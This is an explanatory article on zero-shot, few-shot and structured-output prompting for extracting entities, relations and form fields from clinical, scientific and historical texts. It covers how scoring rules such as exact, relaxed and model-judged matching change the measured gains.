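# Zero-shot, few-shot and advanced prompting for information extraction, and what the gains are worth

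## Information extraction and how it is scored

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured data that follows a fixed set of types. For example, a hospital may want the drugs and doses from its discharge letters, or medical reviewers may want the sample sizes from fifty papers. Early systems relied on hand-written rules and word lists. Later ones learned from text that experts had labelled by hand, which worked better but took a lot of expert time. With large language models, which generate text and can follow written requests, someone can instead describe in a prompt what to extract, and the model returns it. Researchers have measured gains from better prompts ranging from zero to well over ten points on a 100-point scale. How much such a gain is worth depends on the task and, more than newcomers might expect, on the scoring.

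### The tasks

Most of the work falls under four headings, and one sentence from an imaginary clinical note will serve for all of them: *The patient developed a rash after starting metformin 500 mg twice daily.* (Metformin is a diabetes drug.)

Named entity recognition means finding the stretches of text, or spans, that mention things of interest and assigning each a type. If the types are "drug" and "medical problem", *metformin* would be labelled a drug and *rash* a medical problem. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) have the model copy out the whole sentence with a tag around each entity. The tags mark where each entity begins and ends, and a short program can convert the tagged sentence into the word-by-word labels that older systems produce.

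Relation extraction identifies how two entities are related. Given *metformin* and *rash*, the model picks a label from a fixed list, which might include "causes", "treats" and "no relation". Benchmarks usually supply the two entities. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) point out in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* that the task is therefore strictly classification, since a system that starts from raw text must also find the entities and sift through the candidate pairs, most of which are unrelated.

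Event extraction gathers several pieces of information into one record. The words that fill an event's roles are its arguments, so some researchers use the term argument extraction. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, treat a prescription of metformin as a medication event, with the roles drug, dosage and frequency and the arguments *Metformin*, *500mg* and *twice daily*. The sentence about the rash holds a second event, the adverse reaction. A model also has to group the pieces correctly, because it can find all three drugs and all three doses in a note and still attach the wrong dose to a drug.

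In form filling, a system uses a whole document to fill in a fixed list of fields. For the note above, the entries might be metformin under "drug", 500 mg under "dose", twice daily under "frequency" and rash under "adverse reaction". If the form also has a field for "current smoker", somebody has to decide whether it should hold "no", "not documented" or nothing, because the note doesn't mention smoking.

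### Schemas and annotation conventions

That decision is made in the schema, the list of types, fields and allowed values that an extraction must fill. A schema is rarely enough by itself, so whoever labels the test documents also needs rules for applying it, called annotation conventions. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) use a schema for 52 scientific papers, with fields such as population, sample size and effect size. Their codebook adds a definition for each field, criteria for inclusion and exclusion, rules for normalising values and worked examples. They labelled a few papers first, discussed the cases that the schema did not settle and recorded their decisions in the codebook. Another group could well have decided some of those cases differently.

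Span boundaries are a typical case. Someone has to decide whether the problem in the sentence above is *rash* or *a rash*, and whether the drug is *metformin* or *metformin 500 mg*. *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the guidelines of a 2010 clinical challenge, which allow only complete noun phrases and adjective phrases, so *osteoarthritis of the knees* is one entity. In the same example, *arthroscopy* counts as a test, although surgeons also use it to treat joints.

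Models can also disagree with a dataset about an entity's type. CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled news text, classes adjectives derived from names as "miscellaneous". Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, found that a language model labelled the first word of "Permian cash prices" a location, even after training on the collection. A reader who knows of the Permian oil region in Texas might do the same. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes a similar conflict over "adenomatous polyposis coli", which names both a gene and a disease. The reference corpus labels it a disease, following a standard medical thesaurus, but the model takes it for a gene and leaves it unlabelled. According to the paper, experts relabelling the corpus today would probably agree with the model.

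Which mentions should be labelled at all is just as unclear. In one English part of *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, human annotators marked 682 entities. GPT, with the written guidelines in its prompt, marked 1,262, apparently because it counted generic references to organisations as names. Even if GPT found all 682, only 54% of the entities it marked would be correct.

The smoking question also matters in practice. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts for the same schema and ran them with a small GPT-5.4 model on 6,500 hospital discharge summaries. The schema has 17 clinical fields, each with the value "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts therefore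 differed far more over how to label an absence than over whether something was present. Murin used no human labels here, so the result measures consistency, not accuracy.

People also find such conventions hard. In *Extracting Knowledge from Scientific Texts on Patient-Derived Cancer Models*, annotators marked items such as diagnosis, treatment and biomarker, and their agreement was only 53 to 62 out of 100 when spans had to be identical. A model may know a great deal of medicine and still have no way to guess which of several reasonable rules the annotators adopted.

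### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

One source is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt gives the task, the schema and perhaps the guidelines themselves, but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, usually one to about twenty. Hu and colleagues, for instance, included either one or five texts with the entities already tagged. Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 examples, which is well within what researchers call many-shot prompting. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Adapting to a task from examples in the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

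Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on labelled examples of the task, often thousands of them, from which the model learns the task's conventions. Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the four CoNLL-2003 types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous) with the letters A to D and fine-tuning eight language models on the relabelled data. The average score changed by less than 0.2 points out of 100, whether or not the prompt explained the letters. With 14,041 training sentences, the models could learn the types without their names.

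The usual baseline is an encoder model, a smaller and older kind of model of which BERT is the best known. An encoder model labels words or sentences instead of generating text, and it is of little use for extraction until someone fine-tunes it for the task. Medical studies favour variants pretrained on clinical text, such as BioClinicalBERT, while Christou and Tsoumakas use RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, for relations. These models need little computing power to run and perform well. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, a plain BERT tagger scores 91.7 out of 100 on CoNLL-2003. A prompted model has to reach that kind of score before it can replace labelled data.

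### Precision, recall and F1

Scores of this kind start from a count of correct items. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the true items that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. It simplifies to a single fraction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (outputs + true items)

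Suppose a note holds 10 true entities and a model returns 12, of which 8 match exactly. Precision is 8/12 = 0.67, recall is 8/10 = 0.80, and F1 is 16/22 = 0.73. Of the four wrong outputs, two are invented and two each overlap one of the two entities the model missed, as *metformin 500 mg* overlaps *metformin*. If partial matches count as correct, 10 of the same 12 outputs are correct and F1 rises to 20/22 = 0.91.

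Exact matching counts each near miss as two errors, a wrong output and a missed entity. If the model had left out the two near misses, it would have returned 10 items with 8 correct, for an F1 of 16/20 = 0.80. A prompt that leads a model to leave out uncertain answers can therefore raise its exact-match score.

Studies also differ in how they average. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all types and computes one score from the totals, while macro-F1 averages the separate scores for each type or document. If a test set has 90 drugs and 10 adverse reactions, and a model finds every drug, no reactions, and nothing spurious, its micro-F1 is 180/190 = 0.95. Its macro-F1 over the two types is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.50. Entity recognition studies commonly report micro-F1, but macro-F1 is more useful to readers who care about rare types.

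Accuracy can be misleading in relation extraction. In TACRED, a common benchmark, 78.6% of the entity pairs have no relation, so a model that always answers "no relation" is right nearly 80% of the time. Christou and Tsoumakas follow the usual practice of computing micro-F1 over the real relations only, which gives such a model a score of zero.

### Exact, relaxed and model-judged matching

These formulas don't define what counts as correct. Hu and colleagues describe the two classic rules: an exact match has the same boundaries and type as the reference, while a relaxed match needs only the same type and some overlap in text. The choice of rule can change the score greatly. In their tests on synthetic discharge summaries, GPT-4, given only a description of the task, scored 0.514 under exact matching and 0.804 under relaxed matching. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) similarly found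 that the boundaries of single entities were the main source of errors across five datasets.

Form fields have no spans to overlap, so scorers compare strings. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) accepted a product attribute if part of one string was close enough to the other, so "Queen size" counts as a match for "Queen" and "Matte Black" for "Black". Of 3,172 answers that failed the exact test, 737 (23%) passed this fuzzy test. Dwivedi and Soni inspected 50 of the 737 and judged all 50 correct. Their list includes "Purple and silver" for "Purple", which a stricter reader might reject.

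A newer method uses a second language model to compare answers. Sharif and colleagues combine all three approaches. They accept exact matches, then answers whose numerical representations of meaning are sufficiently similar, and they also let a judge model decide whether two answers share the same core meaning. The resulting score depends heavily on the judge's instructions and on how the scorer counts its verdicts. In *From archive to resource* (2026), the judge rates "Oral" as partially correct where the reference is "Oral Gavage", and the scorers then count partially correct values as fully correct. This scoring is unsuitable when the difference between a stomach tube and a tablet matters.

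Tan and colleagues show how much this choice can change a score. Their judge sorts each answer into exact, over-detailed, less detailed or no match. Strict scoring accepts only exact answers, medium scoring also accepts over-detailed ones, and lenient scoring accepts less detailed ones too. On records that pair a study's population with its size or country, the same outputs from five models averaged 20.7 points under strict scoring, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. On records of variables, units and statistical methods, the averages were 35.8, 42.5 and 47.2, so most errors there were real mismatches rather than differences in detail.

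If the rule shifted every score by the same amount, it would not matter for prompting, since a prompting gain is a difference between two scores. It does not shift them equally:

| Model and text | Change to the zero-shot prompt | Gain, exact | Gain, relaxed or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, product descriptions (Dwivedi and Soni) | three worked examples | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
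| GPT-4, discharge summaries (Hu and colleagues) | guidelines and rules against common errors | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4, vaccine safety reports (Hu and colleagues) | guidelines and rules against common errors | 9.2 points | 10.3 points |

For Gemini, two thirds of the gain from the examples disappears under fuzzy matching. The most likely explanation is that the examples taught the model the expected format, "Queen" rather than "Queen size", and little about finding sizes. This is useful if a database requires "Queen", but much less so if a few lines of code can fix the strings afterwards. The test covered only 200 products, and the same examples added almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini under either matching rule.

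On the discharge summaries, the exact score captures little of the improvement. With the longer prompt, GPT-4 found more of the entities (relaxed recall rose from 0.852 to 0.908) but was not much better at marking their boundaries. The test set had 284 entities, so a 1.2-point gain in the exact score comes from only a handful of them. On the vaccine reports, the choice between exact and relaxed matching hardly mattered.

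The matching rule can also close a gap between two models. In *Identifying and Extracting Rare Diseases and Their Phenotypes with Large Language Models*, ChatGPT with a zero-shot prompt scored 0.472 on rare diseases under exact matching, while a fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT scored 0.704. Under relaxed matching they were nearly equal, with ChatGPT at 0.761 and BioClinicalBERT at 0.755.

Model judges can accept harmless differences in wording and reject harmful ones, but they also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues asked two people to label 100 of their judge's decisions independently, and the judge agreed with them in 85% of the cases where they agreed with each other. Mistakes that affect both prompts equally largely cancel out in a comparison, but a bias towards one style of answer does not. If a judge is lenient towards long answers, a prompt that makes the model wordier will look like an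 improvement, and this bias could easily produce an apparent gain of two or three points.

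## Prompts that contain only instructions

Most of the work in writing a zero-shot prompt lies in deciding which of the annotators' conventions the model would not guess.

### The parts of an extraction prompt

Researchers divide these prompts up in slightly different ways. Xi, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, use a task description, an output format, definitions of the types, rules for telling similar types apart, and the input text. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) has a similar list, but starts with a description of the application and adds a small sample of the output. If a form has fields with fixed values, the prompt needs a list of those too. An imaginary note shows what each part does:

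> The patient developed a rash after starting metformin 500 mg twice daily. No history of asthma. Her mother has type 2 diabetes.

The task statement comes first: *Extract the drugs and medical problems from the note below.* This keeps the model from summarising the note or commenting on it, and a capable model will find metformin and the rash. But it may also list asthma, which the patient doesn't have, and her mother's diabetes.

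Type definitions prevent errors of type and scope. For this note they could be *drug: a medicine that the patient has taken* and *problem: a disease, symptom or sign that the patient has or has had*. The second definition rules out the asthma and the mother's diabetes. The definitions in Murin's prompts for discharge summaries mostly address likely confusions. For example, low blood pressure alone does not count as shock, and tobacco does not count as active substance use, a rule nobody could infer from the field name.

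Rules for ambiguous cases specify what the definitions leave open, such as where a span ends: *Copy the words of the note exactly, without articles or doses. Do not infer a problem from a drug.* Without the last rule, a model could reasonably conclude from a mention of metformin, a diabetes drug, that the patient has diabetes.

Prompt writers often find such rules by watching a model fail. Zinnen, Mund and colleagues (2026), in *Lot Machine*, extracted records from scanned German auction catalogues, in which rows of dots connect the descriptions to prices or dimensions. Gemini models got stuck printing dots until the requests timed out, so the prompt includes a rule to ignore them. Another rule is to replace ditto marks with the words they stand for.

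A list of allowed labels stops the model from inventing categories, and an option to abstain keeps it from having to guess. To find out who smokes, the hospital could write *smoker: yes, no or not_documented. Answer "no" only if the note states that the patient does not smoke.* Without the third value, the model would have to guess for this patient. A model can also overuse catch-all labels. Murin's prompts offer 47 possible reasons for admission, describe "other" as a last resort, and list conditions that look like "other" but have their own label.

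The output format prevents answers that a program can't read. The usual choice for forms is JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. Entity recognition is harder to fit into it. Older systems mark every word as the beginning, inside or outside of an entity, but *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025) points out that language models have done poorly with that scheme, and puts tags around the entities instead. The example here needs only two lists and one value, so JSON will do. The whole prompt then reads:

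```
Extract the drugs and medical problems from the note below,
and record whether the patient smokes.

drug: a medicine that the patient has taken.
problem: a disease, symptom or sign that the patient has or has had.

Copy the words of the note exactly, without articles or doses.
Do not infer a problem from a drug.

smoker: yes, no or not_documented. Answer "no" only if the note
states that the patient does not smoke.

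Return one JSON object with the keys drugs, problems and smoker,
and nothing else. Use an empty list if there is nothing to extract.

Note: [text of the note]
```

The right answer for the note above is `{"drugs": ["metformin"], "problems": ["rash"], "smoker": "not_documented"}`. A hospital that also wanted the family history would have to change the definition of a problem. The instructions stay the same for every note, although some newer systems have a model write extra questions for each document.

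### Definitions and rules in a rare-disease study

Xi and colleagues measured the effect of some of these parts. They used 1,041 texts from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, in which experts had labelled rare diseases, other diseases, signs (findings someone else can observe or measure) and symptoms (what the patient reports). GPT-4o extracted one type at a time from 208 test texts, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched a reference string.

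The shortest prompt contained the task, the output format and the text. A second prompt added a definition of the type, and a third also added rules against common mistakes. The table gives the F1 scores for these prompts and for the study's few-shot and fine-tuned systems.

| System | Rare disease | Disease | Sign | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task and format only | 0.614 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.090 |
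| GPT-4o, with definition | 0.587 | 0.273 | 0.309 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4o, with definition and rules | 0.702 | 0.314 | 0.278 | 0.230 |
| GPT-4o, best few-shot prompt | 0.776 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.837 | 0.702 | 0.541 | 0.614 |
| BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.704 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.648 |

On rare diseases, the full prompt raised F1 by nearly 9 points. Recall rose from 0.463 to 0.576, while precision fell from 0.914 to 0.897. Adding only the definition slightly lowered F1. The definition consisted of the official thresholds, such as fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States, which were very likely already in GPT-4o's training data.

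The gain came with two short rules, one to treat abbreviations as separate names and one not to label ordinary diseases as rare. The second rule excludes entities, so the abbreviation rule probably produced most of the extra recall. These texts introduce many diseases by full name and abbreviation, as in "pure autonomic failure (PAF)", and a model that returns only the full name misses one of the two entities.

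For signs, the same two additions lowered F1 from 0.392 to 0.309 and then to 0.278, and recall fell from 0.362 to 0.221. The rules told GPT-4o to leave out symptoms, and it seems to have left out many signs as well. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a workable definition of a sign and that the extra instructions only interfered.

The definition and rules tripled precision on symptoms, from 0.048 to 0.142, but six out of seven answers were still wrong. Of 182 spurious symptoms in the zero-shot runs, 101 exactly matched strings that the experts had labelled as signs. The prompt defined both types, but evidently did not convey how the annotators distinguished them. The test set has only 53 symptoms, so the scores for this type are rough.

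BioClinicalBERT beat all three zero-shot prompts on every type, by only 0.002 on rare diseases and by at least 14 points on the others. Xi and colleagues did not rerun it but took its scores from the earlier study that compared it with ChatGPT on the same corpus, so the difference on rare diseases is too small to be meaningful. The zero-shot prompts also had some help from labelled data, because Xi and colleagues based the prompts' rules on errors they had seen on a validation set. Anyone who wants to copy the method needs some labelled documents too.

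Worked examples helped more than instructions on three of the four types, but no number of examples helped with symptoms. Xi and colleagues added up to 16 examples from the training texts. When they picked examples similar to the input text, few-shot prompting outperformed BioClinicalBERT on rare and ordinary diseases. Random examples did consistently worse. On rare diseases, four examples raised F1 from 0.702 to 0.760 and the cost of a query from 0.19 to 0.64 cents. The table shows the best few-shot setting for each type, chosen by its test score, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

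Xi and colleagues also tried adding one or two seemingly relevant definitions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, to the prompt. This retrieval step seldom helped. With two definitions, zero-shot F1 on rare diseases fell by 0.108. One definition raised F1 on signs by about 0.03, to 0.312, still well below the shortest prompt's score.

Fine-tuning helped most. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o, but after training on the 729 labelled texts it beat the full zero-shot prompt by 13 to 39 points, depending on the type. Much of that difference probably comes from labelling conventions.

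### How much the wording matters

If one rule about abbreviations can matter this much, two careful people writing prompts for the same schema may well get different data. Murin compared three prompts to measure this. One describes the task in continuous prose, another has the model find the relevant passage for each field before giving a value, and the third is a questionnaire with 25 numbered questions. Murin ran all three on 1,500 discharge summaries with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. Both models ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so the differences come from the prompts and the models.

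Raw agreement is a poor measure here, because most notes don't mention most of the 17 clinical fields. Two prompts that answered "not documented" nearly every time would agree nearly every time. Murin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two prompts each answer "not documented" on 80% of notes and "yes" on 20%, and agree on 90% of notes. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

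That is also the median kappa Murin found between phrasings for the small model. The full model's median was 0.68, so it was no more consistent overall, although it was much more consistent on some fields and much less on others.

When Murin merged "no" with "not documented" after the fact, which removes the most common kind of disagreement, the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the full one. Merging categories always removes some disagreements, so part of this rise is mechanical. Still, it shows that the full model was quite consistent about whether a finding was present. All three prompts include the explicit rule that silence means "not documented", and it appears repeatedly in the questionnaire, so stating a rule clearly does not ensure that a model applies it consistently. Murin suggests merging the values where the distinction isn't needed, or recording it in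 a separate field.

For the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 labels, switching models changed the answer more often than rephrasing the prompt did. Rephrasing changed GPT-5.4's label on about one note in eight, while any two prompts gave different labels on 26 to 32% of notes with the small model. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed the label on 46 to 48% of notes, which is about four times the effect of rephrasing for GPT-5.4 but less than twice the effect for the small model.

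Prompts from three independent writers would probably have agreed less. During development, an automated procedure rewrote the questionnaire because its answers often differed from those of the other two prompts, which must have raised agreement. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, since three prompts can agree on a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 used catch-all labels much less often than the small model (26% of its labels against 44%), but this is an improvement only if its more specific labels were right, which nobody can tell without a reference.

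An experiment that compares one zero-shot prompt with one few-shot prompt also compares two wordings, so a small difference between them could disappear if either prompt were reworded.

### Structured output

A prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still drop a bracket, add a comment or write a price as text. Many providers therefore offer a structured output mode. The user supplies a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and their permitted values, and software enforces it while the model writes.

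The usual technique is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. At each step the software works out which tokens can still lead to valid output, sets the probability of the others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. If the schema requires a number for the price, the model can't start the value with a quotation mark or a dollar sign.

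Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this can only help under certain conditions. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to the correct answer. Then:

probability with constraint = probability without constraint / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

Because no Z can exceed 1, the constraint never makes the correct answer less likely. For example, if a model starts a price with a digit 60% of the time and gives the right number 54% of the time, the constraint raises the chance of the right number to 0.54 / 0.60 = 90%. The proof assumes that the prompt and reasoning are the same with and without the constraint, and that the schema allows the correct answer. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error, so the gain is smaller if a few lines of code could have repaired the format.

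The constraint can make the model write a number, but it can't ensure that the number is correct. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79 to 100% of their outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints all of them did. On a shop receipt, two models wrote the prices as text and scored 0 without the constraint, and scored 1 with it. Another task called for a web search and an email. One model wrote an email that fitted the schema but had only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as its body. Another model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a single request.

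Results are mixed for larger models and real extraction tasks. Zinnen and colleagues tested both approaches on their auction catalogues, and *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) did the same with clinical entities. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the providers' structured output modes.

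| Task and study | Model | Measure | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction catalogues (Zinnen and colleagues) | Gemini Flash | similarity to reference | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Auction catalogues | Gemma 4 31B | similarity to reference | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Auction catalogues | InternVL3.5 | similarity to reference | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Japanese clinical entities (*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*) | MedGemma 27B | relaxed F1 | 0.337 | 0.323 |
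| Japanese clinical entities | Qwen3 30B | relaxed F1 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Credit agreements (Ferguson and colleagues) | GPT-5 | fields correct | 86.9% | 70.0% |
| Research papers (Ferguson and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | fields correct | 6.2% | 51.0% |

On the catalogues and the Japanese notes, enforcement changed these models' scores by at most 3 points. The compressed models that Zinnen and colleagues ran on their own hardware needed it, because they never produced valid JSON from the prompt alone.

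The effects were much larger on the long documents, in both directions. Over all 210 attempts, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, although the technique is meant to raise it. This happened mainly because providers support only some schemas. All three rejected the résumé schema, which had yielded 26 valid outputs from the prompt alone, and this accounts for most of the net loss of 30.

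Ferguson and colleagues suspect that enforcement also distracts a model from the document, citing GPT-5's drop on credit agreements. But that test had only ten agreements with 13 fields each, so two agreements without usable output would be enough to explain the drop. On research papers, which need very long outputs, both GPT models did far better with enforcement. No model produced a valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields, with or without enforcement. These models date from 2025, and limits on schemas may have loosened since.

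Constraining the output needs more care with models that reason before answering. In the Japanese study, one reasoning-oriented model fell from a relaxed F1 of 0.150 to zero when the constraint covered its whole output, probably because it had no room left to reason. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of requesting JSON from that of enforcing it. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by less than 6 points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one model, 4.4 for another and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

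This seems to contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, but the proof's conditions may not have held. In their experiments, which used reasoning puzzles and mathematics rather than extraction, most of the apparent damage came from comparing different prompts and output formats. A grammar that makes a model answer before it has reasoned creates this kind of mismatch. The practical remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer.

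Even a constraint that leaves accuracy unchanged can make errors harder to spot. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) concludes from tests on small models that constraints do harm when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong answers. A well-formed record with the wrong dose goes straight into the database, while a malformed one stops the program and prompts someone to investigate. It therefore helps to score validity and content separately, as *LLMStructBench* (2026) does, and to count missing fields apart from wrong values.

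## Adding worked examples to the prompt

A worked example pairs an input text with its correct extraction, and it usually sits between the instructions and the text to be processed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, drew wide attention to this technique. Until then, adapting a language model to a new task had mostly meant fine-tuning it, but GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It could read only a few thousand tokens at a time, which left little room for long examples. Some recent models can read around a million, enough for hundreds of examples.

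Examples work because a language model continues whatever text it receives, and they change which continuation is likely. If I stands for the instructions, E for the examples and x for the new text, the model aims for the output y with the highest probability

P(y | I, E, x)

In a zero-shot prompt, E is empty. The examples do not change the model, so every request has to include them, and the user pays for them each time.

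### What an example can convey

The zero-shot prompt for drugs, problems and smoking told the model to copy the words of the note exactly, without articles or doses. Suppose the next note reads *Severe headache since Monday, relieved by ibuprofen.* The instructions don't settle whether the problem is *headache* or *severe headache*, and both answers would obey them. One worked example can decide it:

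```
Example note: Mild nausea after lunch. Took ondansetron.
Example output: {"drugs": ["ondansetron"], "problems": ["nausea"],
                 "smoker": "not_documented"}
```

The output leaves out *mild*, so a model that follows the pattern will return *headache*. The same lines show the format, the field names and what to write when a note doesn't mention smoking.

The example doesn't state the rule, so a model might conclude that it should drop all describing words and shorten *type 2 diabetes* to *diabetes*. A second example in which *chronic kidney disease* stays whole would make that less likely, but a written rule ("leave out words for severity") would be shorter and clearer here. Examples are most useful when the prompt writer can recognise a right answer but finds the rule hard to put into words.

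*Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (Dey, Powell and colleagues, 2025) labels the clinical and social consequences of opioid use in Reddit posts. Its guidelines exclude pronouns, so the entity in "I lost my job" is *lost my job*, including the verb. In "I was homeless because of drugs", the entity is only *homeless*. The guidelines mark *went to rehab* in one sentence, but only *rehab* is correct in another, according to a discussion of earlier labelling errors. "My brother lost his job" contains no entity, because only the writer's own experiences count. An example with an empty output can show the model this kind of limit.

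### Results with two to 32 examples

Examples can help with one part of a task and slightly hurt another. Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025) found this in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, where they tested six models on 1,530 sentences from chemistry papers about making zeolites, porous minerals that industry uses as catalysts. Each sentence describes steps such as adding, stirring or heating. For each step, the models had to choose its type from a list of 16 and copy out its trigger, the word that signals the step. In *Silicate was added to water and stirred for 15 min*, the triggers are *added* and *stirred*.

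The zero-shot prompt already defined all 16 types, and the few-shot prompt added two or three worked examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Event types, no examples | Event types, 2–3 examples | Triggers, no examples | Triggers, 2–3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.5 | 85.4 | 70.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.7 | 87.5 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
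| DeepSeek, non-reasoning | 80.6 | 79.3 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.2 | 83.5 |

Trigger scores improved by 6 to 55 points. Without examples, models tended to copy whole phrases, such as *stirred for 15 min*, and a few examples were enough to show that the annotators wanted single words. The published trigger score for the sixth model, o4-mini, can't be right, because it would require a recall above 100%. But the model's precision on triggers rose from 75.0 to 84.4.

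With examples, all six models did slightly worse on event types. The definitions had presumably already given the models what they needed, and the examples covered only a few of the 16 types. Two or three examples also can't cover every word that a model might mislabel. Rathore and colleagues describe a model that invented a type called "Disperse" for the word *dispersed*, which the experts count as a case of adding.

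The effect of examples can also depend on how answers are scored. Jang, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons*, asked six models to pick out the terms in a health record that matter most to the patient. They used 90 notes labelled by physicians, two differently worded prompts, and either no examples or two random ones. For the ten top-ranked terms, adding examples lowered F1 in seven of 12 comparisons under a relaxed rule that accepts any answer containing the physicians' term, but raised it in nine of 12 under a stricter rule that penalises extra words.

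The examples seem to have taught the models to give shorter answers, but not which terms matter. Two examples could hardly have taught that, since the two physicians who labelled each note agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51). Jang and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting had no clear advantage, which fits the relaxed scores but understates the gain in the strict ones.

In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026) at Stanford used examples only to correct errors. They had GPT-5 fill in 22 fields about lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor lymph drainage. With zero-shot prompts, accuracy was above 90% on every field except compressive wraps (78%) and pneumatic pumps (82%). When they inspected the output closely, they found that GPT-5 misunderstood what counted as a wrap, a pump, surgery or trauma.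 For instance, surgery was meant to include lymph node transfers but not wound cleaning.

Fisher and colleagues added examples to the prompts for wraps and surgery, and clarified the wording for pumps, trauma and one other treatment. In the final check on 50 patients, the model's answers for wraps and pumps were all correct, so rewording worked as well as examples for those two fields. The gain can't be credited to the prompts alone, because the researchers also changed which summaries the model read for some fields, and the checkers could see the model's answers as they worked.

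Few-shot prompting helped less with the Reddit posts. Dey and colleagues gave three models zero, three or five examples, choosing the labelled posts closest in meaning to each test post. They scored 278 test posts with a relaxed F1.

| Model | No examples | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

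Dey and colleagues say that adding three examples gained less than 4 points for all models, but their table shows a 7-point gain for Llama. Going from three examples to five lowered the score by a point for two of the models. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every comparison, so none of these changes is well established. All three models also had to label the posts word by word, which language models do badly, and this may have lowered their scores with or without examples.

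*NER4all or Context is All You Need* (Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues, 2025) found no gain from examples until the prompt included 16 of them. GPT-4o marked people, places and organisations in a 1921 travel guide to Berlin. With a German prompt, the average F1 over 25 test pages was 0.87 without examples, between 0.84 and 0.86 with one to eight, 0.88 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Recall improved the most, from 0.84 to 0.89, and historians care about it more than precision because they can discard wrong entries by hand. Scores varied from page to page, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.10, so a 2-point difference over 25 pages is weak evidence of a gain.

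The zero-shot prompt in that experiment was unusually thorough. It described the book and its period and included notes addressing errors that Hiltmann and colleagues had seen earlier, such as a rule that restaurants count as organisations. A prompt without this background scored 0.81. Explaining the source and the rules therefore added about 6 points, three times as much as the 32 examples added afterwards.

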